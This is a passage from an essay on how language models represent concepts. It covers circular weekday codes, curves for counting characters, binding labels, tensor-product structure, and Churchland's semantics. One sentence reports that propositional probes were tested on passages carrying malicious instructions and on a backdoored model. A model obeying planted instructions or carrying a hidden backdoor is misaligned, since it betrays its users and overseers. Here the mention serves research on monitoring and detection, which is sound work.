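To test whether the circle of days mattered in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced the model's point on it with another day's point and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the angle determined the day. The points for phrases such as "very late on Monday" were also shifted towards the next day.

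The circle therefore encodes which day the prompt mentions, and later layers use that information. But a model could look up the day from seven labelled points in any arrangement, so these experiments don't show that the model rotates anything.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the rotation in Llama-3.1-8B but found ordinary addition. The model answered 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly when the number to add was no more than one full cycle. To answer a question such as "What is six months after August?", it combined the two inputs at the last token, in layer 18. The researchers found the circle of months at the word "August", but could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

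They copied the relevant part of the state at layer 18 into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. If it had already worked out the month, the copied state should have contained *February*. Across the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too large, and never gave a month. The states for 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. So the model adds the month's number to the offset, and later layers convert the sum back into a month.

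The model uses separate circles for the addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 has the same position as 4, so the angle gives the last digit. On the circle with period 2, the angle shows whether the number is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues traced these calculations to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it to 86%. For each period, the 28 neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle corresponds to the correct sum.

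Some circles in this model therefore pass the exploitation test, but they represent numbers rather than days or months. Steering along them changed the answers to weekday and month questions as predicted, though only at ten times the normal strength. The finding covers one model, and small transformers trained only on modular addition do calculate on circles that fit the cycle. But it shows how easily one could mistake a model's method by inferring it from a representation whose shape fits the task.

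### A curve that counts characters

The best evidence that a language model uses a curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks well at every width by the third line.

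When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count from the activations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is possible because a curve can rise steadily in one direction while winding in others, as a spiral staircase does. The probe detects only the steady rise, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

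The winding is useful for comparing two quantities. Let $i$ be the number of characters so far and $k$ the line width. If the model stored both along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing as the line fills up and doesn't mark the end. Now put both on a circle, at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$, with $\omega$ small enough that the counts don't go all the way round. Rotate the count's vector by $5\omega$ and take the dot product:

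$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega(i+5)\\ \sin\omega(i+5)\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega k\\ \sin\omega k\end{pmatrix} = \cos\omega(k-i-5).$$

This is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width.

Claude does something similar with its more complicated curve. Attention uses several heads, each with its own matrices for comparing tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate the curve for character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. This rotation raised the cosine similarity between the probe directions for counts and widths from at most about 0.25 to close to 1, where 1 means they point the same way. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

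Changing the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line, and erasing those dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. By Mallory's standard, this is a structural representation, because the model uses the relation between two vectors, measured by their dot product, to work out the relation between two lengths.

It is less clear how closely a model has to follow an ideal curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a version of a model trained further on breaking lines with another trained to make its activations match an idealised helix. The helix-trained version fitted the helix much better over counts from 20 to 150 ($R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.73), but its line-breaking error was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the version trained on the task. Erasing the helix had little effect within the normal range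 of counts, though it increased errors on wider lines. This suggests a model can have other ways of keeping track of the count.

### Steering along a curve

The shape of a representation also matters to anyone who wants to change it. If the weekday circle has radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and about 0.8 from the nearest day, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other. Someone who wanted to move the model's state gradually from Monday to Thursday would do better to follow the circle.

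In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long sequences of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations traced a curve.

They then tried to change the model's state so that it would predict numbers around 500 instead of 300. Moving in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 changed the mean but made the spread much too large. Moving along a smooth curve through the intermediate averages also changed the mean, but kept the spread much closer to 100. The curves for the mean and the spread did not simply add together, which is evidence against the idea that activations are always sums of separate curves.

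These edits changed the last layer, where the model only has to convert its state into predictions, so they don't show that earlier layers calculate with the curve. The wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the state was broken. When the source switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The straight route may have led to a state resembling ordinary uncertainty rather than the one the researchers wanted.

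Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. As they moved activations from one average to the next, the model's outputs changed smoothly. In these cases, as in the one with the bell curves, a position on the curve affects the output, but nobody has shown that the model compares two positions. Shea's idea of an organized family of representations, in which similar vehicles have similar contents, fits these cases. He argues that this organization can make a calculation such as addition easier even without structural representation.

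### Are any of these pictures?

Maley regards even a thermometer as a simple case of structural representation, so all these curves could count as structural on his account. None of them is a picture in the full sense. Wednesday's position on the circle is roughly (−0.22, 0.97), and neither number stands for a part of Wednesday. The model's state at the word "Wednesday" is a single point, and the other points on the circle are states it could be in at other times. The curves are therefore more like a dial, which shows one reading at a time, than a wall map, which shows all its towns at once.

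When a prompt mentions several cities, the model's representation is closer to a map, because each city has its own vector and attention can compare them. But it omits towns that the prompt doesn't mention, and no part of it stands for the land between the cities. A better candidate for a map-like representation is found in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, whose activations at a single token contain the state of every square.

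These curves are also distributed, since each of the six dimensions that hold the character count is a pattern over many units. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarise a related argument by the philosopher Colin Klein that language models can represent complex structures in the world even though their own formats are much simpler than ours.

### Putting a broken curve back together

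The sparsity penalty that favours a separate item for "short" can also split a perfect circle into separate items. An autoencoder could rebuild all seven days of the week from four items, pointing left, right, up and down. Wednesday would then need 0.22 of the left item and 0.97 of the up item, giving a penalty of about $1.20\lambda$, whereas using a single item that points directly at Wednesday gives a penalty of only $\lambda$. Each day that isn't on an axis therefore tends to get its own item, and the list of items doesn't record that the days form a circle.

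Bhalla and colleagues call this outcome shattering. In the opposite outcome, capture, the same small group of items describes the whole curve. The autoencoders they trained on Llama-3.1-8B fell in between, with many overlapping and partly redundant items for each curve. On the curve for years, some items were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. Claude's representation of character count split more neatly into ten features, which covered 150 counts with two or three active at a time.

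To recover the curve, a search has to work out which items belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped items that point in similar directions. This would work on an ideal circle, where neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of about 0.62, so each day links to the next even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. In practice, the items that cover a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping items on known curves for colours, days and temperatures, and found that similarity of direction failed to separate the curves.

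Patterns of joint activity worked better. One of the two best methods used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 when item $i$ is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each combination of active and inactive items the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often item $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two items tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Items for different days, for example, may rarely be active together, so a strong negative coupling can be as informative as a positive one. The search is therefore for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

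This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without anyone specifying what to look for. It also found a group that nobody had described before, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because items that respond to several things blur the patterns.

Researchers who already suspect that a model represents some quantity can start without a dictionary. They can vary the quantity, average the activations at each value, and look at the shape the averages form, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. They still have to find out what the model does with that shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, regrouping the dictionary items for months might recover the circle of months, but it wouldn't show that the model adds months as ordinary numbers, at a token and layer where researchers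 could not find that circle.

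## How do networks combine concepts into a claim?

Neither a list of directions nor a collection of curves records which concept goes with which. Suppose a model is given a text stating that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru. A layer with two units represents Greg as (1, 0), Ana as (0, 1), Italy as (1, 1) and Peru as (1, −1). If the layer just adds these vectors, it gets (3, 1). The total would be the same if Greg lived in Peru and Ana in Italy, so it doesn't show where either of them lives.

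A bigger layer would not help, because adding concepts together does not record how they are arranged, as in the example of the dog that bites the man. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A model that can correctly output where Greg lives must have some way of solving it, and that solution affects what we would have to look for to find a claim in its activations.

### The argument from systematicity

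Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built a famous attack on connectionism around this problem in 1988. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Greg admires Ana can also think that Ana admires Greg.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that thinking consists of processes that respond to the arrangement. Sentences have this kind of structure.
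4. Connectionist networks have no arranged parts. They have only units that are active to various degrees and connections between them.
5. So either networks are the wrong theory of thinking, or they are a way of building a sentence-like system, in which case the sentence-like system does the explaining.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) rejected the choice offered in the conclusion. He argued that what a traditional theory treats as one symbol is usually a pattern over many "subsymbols", the activities of individual units. The network performs numerical operations on these subsymbols. At a coarse level of description, the result can look like the application of rules to symbols, but the network does not use any rules, and its behaviour will typically depart from them in places. A symbolic description can therefore approximate the network's behaviour well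 without describing its mechanism.

Chalmers attacked the claim that networks lack arranged parts. He argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case, as they stated it, would apply to every network, even one built to implement a language of thought, which they agreed was possible. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* recounts that in 1993 he also accused them of a "lack of imagination", because formats unlike language might also support systematic thought. Neither reply removes the need to explain how a network, whatever its format, can reuse the same concepts in different arrangements to represent both thoughts about Greg and Ana.

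### Multiplying instead of adding

Smolensky proposed such a way in 1990, the tensor product. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, each of which occupies a role. In the sentence "cats chase dogs", for instance, *cats* fills the role of subject. In our example the countries are the fillers, and each person supplies a role, such as *where Greg lives*. We multiply each role's vector by its filler's vector to get a grid, as we did to store the facts about the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, and then add the grids:

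$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If Greg lives in Peru and Ana in Italy, the grid is different:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

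To find out where Greg lives, we multiply the grid by his vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is Italy. The same calculation on the second grid gives (1, −1), or Peru. The numbers in the earlier matrix were weights, whereas these are the activations of four units while the model deals with one passage.

No unit in the grid stands for Italy. The top row does belong to Greg, but only because his vector happens to be (1, 0). If we make Greg $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1)$ and Ana $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1)$, the first grid becomes

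$$\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Half of each $\sqrt2$ in the grid now comes from Greg's country and half from Ana's, but multiplying the grid by Greg's new vector still gives (1, 1), the vector for Italy. The grid is in effect a proposition, since it would be false if Greg lived in Peru, and the same vector for Italy could be combined with the vector for any other person.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product are not really present and so cannot cause anything. The words of a written sentence are physically on the page, but Italy's vector (1, 1) is not a row or a column of the last grid. Their standard seems too strict. Subtracting the grid for Greg and Italy removes the answer about Greg and leaves the answer about Ana unchanged, so the part has its own effect on what the network can do. They also objected that one could build a network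 with tensor products that represents *Greg admires Ana* but not the reverse, so the format allows systematicity without guaranteeing it. They were right, but for a trained network we can examine what the training produced.

A full tensor product needs a great deal of room. Two vectors of 5,120 numbers, the size in one of the models discussed below, would need a grid of about 26 million. A network could compress the grid with a further linear step, and the result is then a sum in which each role has its own matrix:

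$$r = A\,x + B\,y .$$

Here $x$ is Greg's country, $y$ is Ana's, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ act as slots. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that attention does something similar when it copies information between tokens, since each head multiplies what it copies by a matrix. Slots can overlap but don't have to. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers trained to predict the next token represent separate factors of their data in perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

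Slots would complicate the search for features. A sparse autoencoder trained on vectors like $r$ would probably learn two features for Italy, one for each slot, and nothing in the dictionary would connect them. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features, and describe how they could mislead someone trying to make a model less toxic. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one. A probe trained on the vectors at harmless words that follow toxic ones would learn the direction for *the previous word was toxic*. Removing that direction might have little effect if the model relies more on whether the current word is toxic. This case is hypothetical, but several groups have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for changing it.

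### A verdict is not a structure

A probe that sorts true statements from false ones shows only that the network's activations encode a truth value for each statement, not that the network represents the statement as a combination of parts. The small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained gave a number close to 1 for "Dogs have fur", and no part of that number stands for dogs or for fur. A language model could likewise represent *the last statement was true* without keeping the statement itself.

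To show that a network holds a claim as a structured whole, researchers need to change one part of the claim, or only how its parts are paired. The network should then give answers that fit the altered claim, and its other answers should stay the same.

### Labels that match

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran experiments of this kind, mostly on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. They gave it short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. Names and countries varied at random, so the model could not have learned the pairings in training and had to represent them in its activations.

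They proposed that the model adds a matching label to both members of a pair. In our example,

$$z_{\text{Greg}} = f_{\text{Greg}} + b_1, \qquad z_{\text{Italy}} = f_{\text{Italy}} + b'_1,$$
$$z_{\text{Ana}} = f_{\text{Ana}} + b_2, \qquad z_{\text{Peru}} = f_{\text{Peru}} + b'_2 .$$

The vectors $f$ represent the concepts, and $b_1$ and $b'_1$ are labels that mean something like *first pair*. To output where Greg lives, the model searches for the country whose label matches his.

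Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the activations at one country with those from another passage. The model then assigned the new country to the right person and kept the other person's country the same. Next they swapped the model's position information for the two names. This made almost no difference, which suggests that the model does not match people to countries by how close together the words are.

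Their most telling test changed only the labels. They averaged the difference between the second and first names' representations over 500 samples, which cancelled out the particular names and left an estimate of $b_2 - b_1$. Adding this estimate to the first name's representation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their labels.

| Change to the activations | Accuracy on the original passage |
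|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| Swap the labels of the names | 0–1% |
| Swap the labels of the countries | 0–3% |
| Swap both | 97–99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–100% |

After the edit, the model gave the other person's country almost every time, and it answered correctly again when the researchers swapped both sets of labels. If the edit had only disrupted the model's processing, the model would have chosen between the two countries at random and been right about half the time. Since the people and countries stayed the same and only their pairing changed, this is good evidence that the model represented them as a structured whole.

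That whole is spread across several activation vectors. The scheme works because the vectors stay at separate tokens, where attention can compare them. If we added up the four vectors above, the total would again be the same for both pairings, since each label appears once either way. A search that examines one vector at a time could find Greg and a label, but not the claim that he lives in Italy. The label would also be hard to recognise. Wattenberg and Viégas, who describe such labels as binding by reference, warn that they could show up as features with no interpretation in terms of anything in the text.

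Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the edits worked better as models grew. The labels were also fairly general. In a version with three people, where guessing gives 33%, the model was 88% accurate with labels estimated from the same task, 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with labels from one about biographies. But the passages were short and formulaic, and on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

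In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied nine models and found that in longer lists, matching by position becomes unreliable for items in the middle. The models supplement it with two other methods. When asked who loves pie, a model can find the person through the paired word, *pie*, or follow a pointer directly to the name. An experiment that swaps only the positional labels in a long passage may therefore leave other traces of the original pairing intact.

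### Probes that assemble propositions

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding labels to build a tool that outputs whole propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). They worked with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gave a country, a job and a favourite food for each of two people, so there were six propositions to recover.

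The tool begins with four ordinary linear probes, which check every token at layer 20 for a name, a country, a job or a food. For each country, job or food they detect, it then picks the name with the highest binding score. The score depends on a matrix $H$ that measures whether two labels match, and finding $H$ is the clever part of the method. The researchers took a passage about two people and moved both pairs of labels to their midpoints, so that the model could no longer tell who lived where and gave the right answer a probability of about one half. They then pushed the names apart along a direction $x$ and the countries apart along a direction $y$, and measured the new probability, $F(x, y)$. It should rise only when $x$ and $y$ work as matching labels. The matrix is the rate at which the two directions reinforce each other:

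$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y).$$

Because $H$ comes from the model's own answers, it can pick up labels that the training passages never used.

Feng and colleagues trained the tool on simple templates, then tested it on the same information rewritten as short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored it by dividing the number of propositions it got right by the number of distinct propositions in its list and the true list combined. If each list has six propositions and they share five, the score is 5/7. The tool's scores came within 10% of those the researchers got by questioning the model directly. They also tried passages with malicious instructions, a model with a planted backdoor, and questions that invited gender stereotypes. In all three settings, the extracted propositions matched the passage more closely than the model's answers did.

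A lookup procedure written by the researchers assembles the propositions, so the output would look like logic whatever was inside the model. There is better evidence that the pairing belongs to the model, since Feng and colleagues found $H$ by intervening on the model and confirmed that changes within the directions it picks out alter which person is paired with which attribute. There is less evidence for the relation, because the tool never reads *lives in* from the activations. It infers the relation from the fact that Italy is a country, and it cannot mark that Greg has left Italy or never lived there. It also could not distinguish who admires whom, because both would be names. Feng and colleagues leave roles of that kind, and facts that change during a passage, to future work. The tool also does not record the model's attitude to each proposition, which Chalmers would want to know.

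### Replacing a model's vectors with an equation

The broadest evidence for structure of Smolensky's kind came in August 2026, from a team that included Smolensky. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks that nobody had designed to use tensor products had learned to use them anyway. For a given input, they write the network's activation vector as

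$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

Each $f_i$ is the vector for a filler, such as a word, each $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication that produced the grids above. The researchers choose which roles to try, and training finds the filler and role vectors, along with $W$ and $b$, that make the equation's output best match the network's activations. The researchers then replace the real activations with this output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

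The first experiments used small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, the equation could replace the network's own vectors at least 97% of the time on average, across four network designs and three tasks. When every letter had the same role, the equation recorded only which letters were present, and it did badly. But that simple equation worked well when the task was to put the letters in alphabetical order, for which the original order doesn't matter, so the networks seem to have learned structure when the task required it.

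Language models posed a further problem, because they spread a sentence over many tokens. McCoy and colleagues first looked at the full stop, where a model has processed the whole sentence. In seven models, a separate decoder could reconstruct every sentence of the kind "The spy helped the poet" from the vector at that point, and it did just as well from the equation with roles for subject, verb and object. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the vector seems to record mainly the order of the words. These results don't show that the models use this information, because the researchers added the decoder themselves.

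They addressed this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. This time they replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer with vectors from the equation, and let the model itself produce the answer. The best version of the equation assumed that each token's vector describes that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task. With the equation's vectors, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

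An equation can approximate the activations well and still have the wrong terms, so the team also edited individual terms. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for *polite* describing the object and added the one for *polite* describing the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the economists were polite. Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks worked 90% of the time on average. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure mostly failed. Together with the label swaps by Feng and Steinhardt, these are the clearest demonstrations that a language model represents claims as structured wholes, because they change only how the words are combined.

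The edits also showed that the structure is spread across the vectors of multiple tokens. Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to replace that word with another, but to change a word's role, the researchers had to edit the vectors of other tokens too.

The edits alone don't show that the model reuses parts, because they could also work if it had an unrelated code for each combination, such as one direction for *Greg as subject* and another for *Greg as object*. To test this possibility, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the equation, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested the equation on them. If each combination had its own arbitrary code, the other examples would give no information about the missing ones. The equation did much better than arbitrary codes would allow in nearly all the letter networks, and in the language models' vectors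 at full stops. This comes close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand that the same parts recur in new arrangements, even though the networks had no such parts built in.

The method can only confirm structures that researchers have already thought of, because they have to guess the roles. The equation may also contain distinctions that the network lacks. The GPT-OSS experiments used a single model and artificial inputs from a few templates.

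### Can a simple format represent a complex structure?

Colin Klein argues that language models represent complex structures in much simpler formats, and his argument is a reason not to overinterpret such results. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025), a draft that preceded his 2026 paper on the subject, defines a format by what a system can do to a representation and what stays the same when the system does it. A set has members but no order, while a list has an order, so one can sort it or go through it from start to finish. Trees and graphs have more structure than a list, and Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs something of that kind.

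Klein then asks which formats a transformer's operations can support. Without added information about position, a transformer ignores the order of its input. Shuffling the input tokens just shuffles the outputs in the same way, so "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" would be equivalent. Klein compares the residual stream to a bag of Scrabble tiles. Engineers get round the problem by giving the model information about each token's position, which is like writing a number on every tile. The order can then be read from the numbers, but the tiles are still loose in the bag.

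Most language models also have a mask, which prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones. This imposes a real order, so Klein concludes that their format is at least a list, and he argues that it is also at most a list. In "To fish, you need a rod", the word *fish* is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun. A reader can tell which only from the later words, but the model cannot revise its vector for *fish* after processing them. A tree would have to attach later words to earlier ones, which the mask seems to prevent.

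Klein admits that this argument is not conclusive. The vector at a later word could contain a description of the whole tree so far, including the fact that *fish* turned out to be a verb. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, since it would need room for arbitrarily complex structures at every position.

The work on GPT-OSS suggests that models can combine concepts into a claim, at least in a limited way. In the equation that worked best, each token's vector represented all the earlier tokens and their roles, and the researchers had to edit several tokens to change a sentence's structure. This result makes Klein's doubt about the mechanism look weaker.

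But he could answer that the equation supports him. It is an unordered sum of labelled pairs, so it resembles a bag of tiles with more elaborate writing on them. The ANU School of Philosophy's announcement of his talk *Transformers and the Format of Thought* describes the issue as whether structured representations have any advantage over the "mere representation of structure". By his own definition of format, the answer depends on what the model does with labels such as *adjective describing the subject*, and McCoy and colleagues do not try to explain how the model computes with them. More deeply nested clauses would be a useful test. A model that builds trees should handle them by reusing the same few roles, whereas a model with a fixed stock of labels should start to fail when it runs out of labels.

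## Can a concept be found if its content depends on the system that has it?

In the binding experiments, researchers called a vector *Italy* because the word "Italy" had produced it. They could then move the vector from one person to another without asking how closely the model's concept of Italy resembles ours. According to one view in the philosophy of mind, they have to ask that question, because a representation's meaning depends on its position among all the other representations in the same system. If this view is right, someone searching a network for a human concept might be looking for something the network cannot contain.

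### Churchland's map of similarities

Paul Churchland, who doubted that beliefs exist, also developed an account of what minds have instead. In *Neurosemantics* (2007), he describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in the activation spaces of neurons, rather than as wordlike elements of an inner language.

The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), an essay by Churchland's former student Matthew Brown, illustrates the idea with a network that learns to sort faces into male and female. After training, similar faces produce nearby activation vectors. Typical male faces gather in one dense region and typical female faces in another, and these regions are the concepts. Ambiguous faces fall near the border and exaggerated ones at the extremes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Plato's Camera*, a review of Churchland's 2012 book, explains that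 a particular person's face has a smaller region of its own. A noisy or incomplete picture can still produce a vector in the right region, which Churchland calls vector completion and treats as a basic form of inference.

Suppose a network has regions for dogs, wolves, cats and light bulbs. The dog region is close to the wolf region, further from the cat region and far from the light bulb region. A second network with more units, and different ones, could still have the concept of a dog if its regions were arranged in the same way. In a third network, which distinguished only dogs from light bulbs, a region that responded to dogs might mean no more than *animal*.

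Brown thinks the account applies well to language models. Human language has structure, so a model trained on it should form a map of that structure, and if the text contains knowledge about the world, the map should too. But the model would get this knowledge second-hand, through language, which Churchland often criticised as a poor way of representing things.

### Can two systems share a concept?

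Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that, on this view, a difference anywhere in a system changes every concept in it, because each concept's content depends on its relations to all the others. What you mean by "dog" would depend on what you mean by "light bulb". Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, no two people would share a concept, and Fodor and Lepore argued that this would make communication and psychological explanation impossible.

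In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) imagine two people who agree about Nebraska in every respect but one. The first thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the second has never heard of Guadalajara. The problem is whether they have the same concept of Nebraska. An interpretability researcher would face this problem even in a single model. If further training taught the model something about Guadalajara, its concept of Nebraska would change, and strictly speaking the researcher's label for that concept would be out of date.

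Churchland answered that concepts only have to be similar. Fodor and Lepore reply that things are always similar in some respect, and that it matters which respect we choose. A space whose dimensions include nose width may predict which faces look alike, but it won't if we replace that dimension with the person's weight. They also doubt that similar contents can explain behaviour as well as identical ones do. A landscape with a tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without one, but an animal needs to respond to the two quite differently.

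The tiger example shows that high overall similarity can hide the one difference that matters, but similarity can still be useful. Two people who disagree about Guadalajara may still behave alike in everything to do with farming in Nebraska, and their concepts are similar enough for explaining how they farm. So anyone who claims that a model shares one of our concepts should say in what respects it does and what the claim is meant to explain.

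### Comparing distances

Similarity between systems is hard even to define if their spaces have different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed to ignore the dimensions and compare distances. They show the same stimuli to two networks, $X$ and $Y$, and record the activation vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$ for each stimulus $i$. Within each network they measure the distance between every pair of vectors, and then they correlate the two lists:

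$$\text{similarity} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j .$$

Suppose a network with two units represents red as (0, 0), orange as (0, 1) and blue as (3, 1), and a network with three units represents them as (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 4) and (2, 8, 4). No unit in one network corresponds in any obvious way to a unit in the other. But the distances in the first network are 1 from red to orange, 3 from orange to blue and about 3.16 from red to blue, and the distances in the second are exactly twice as long, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either space would not change that correlation.

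Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples to the networks in four codes, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three of the codes recorded how much light a sample reflected at various wavelengths. Networks that used these three codes had correlations above 0.8 with one another, and networks that shared a code had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units also correlated closely if they shared a code, averaging about 0.93.

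The fourth code was only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. Networks that used it matched the others less well, and in the second experiment the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell suspected that they had trained those networks too briefly. Another possible reason is that a sample's place in the list carries little information about how its light resembles that of other samples. All the networks learned the same five categories, so some of the agreement between them came from the design of the experiment.

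Fodor and Lepore were unimpressed, because the method compares states of neurons and they had asked about contents. They suggest that you and I might agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while you also think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our spaces would match on the three dimensions we share, but our concepts of rock would surely differ. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that one can compare two spaces by finding a copy of the smaller inside the larger, but it is less damaging to the correlation of distances. If the stimuli included turtles and other animals, rocks would be closer to them in your space than in mine, and the correlation would fall.

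The correlation still doesn't determine how much disagreement is too much. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't resolve the worry about people who know different things. All their networks were trained on the same colour samples, and none had the equivalent of an extra fact about Guadalajara.

### What distances leave out

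Suppose a network represents red, green and blue as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is $\sqrt2$ apart, so we can assign the three names to the points in any of six ways without changing the distances between colors. The distances therefore don't determine which point represents red. The circle of weekdays has the same problem. We can start the names at any of the seven points and go in either direction, which gives 14 assignments with the same distances, but only one matches the model's placement of all seven days.

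Irregular arrangements are easier to identify. In the example with distances of 1, 3 and 3.16, only one assignment fits. But even then, we can tell which colour a point stands for only by comparing the distances with those in another system whose points we have already named. Laakso and Cottrell could name theirs because they knew which sample had produced each vector. A point stood for a red sample because a red sample had caused it.

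Fodor and Lepore read Churchland as coming to accept that causal links of this kind give the dimensions of a space their meaning. They ask why this should be true only of dimensions. If red things give the redness dimension its content by causing activity along it, dogs could give the concept of a dog its content in the same way, and the concept's position in the space would be irrelevant.

### OthelloGPT

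The board game Othello has a symmetry like that of the three colours. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If we swapped the colour of every disc and also whose turn it was, the legal moves would stay the same.

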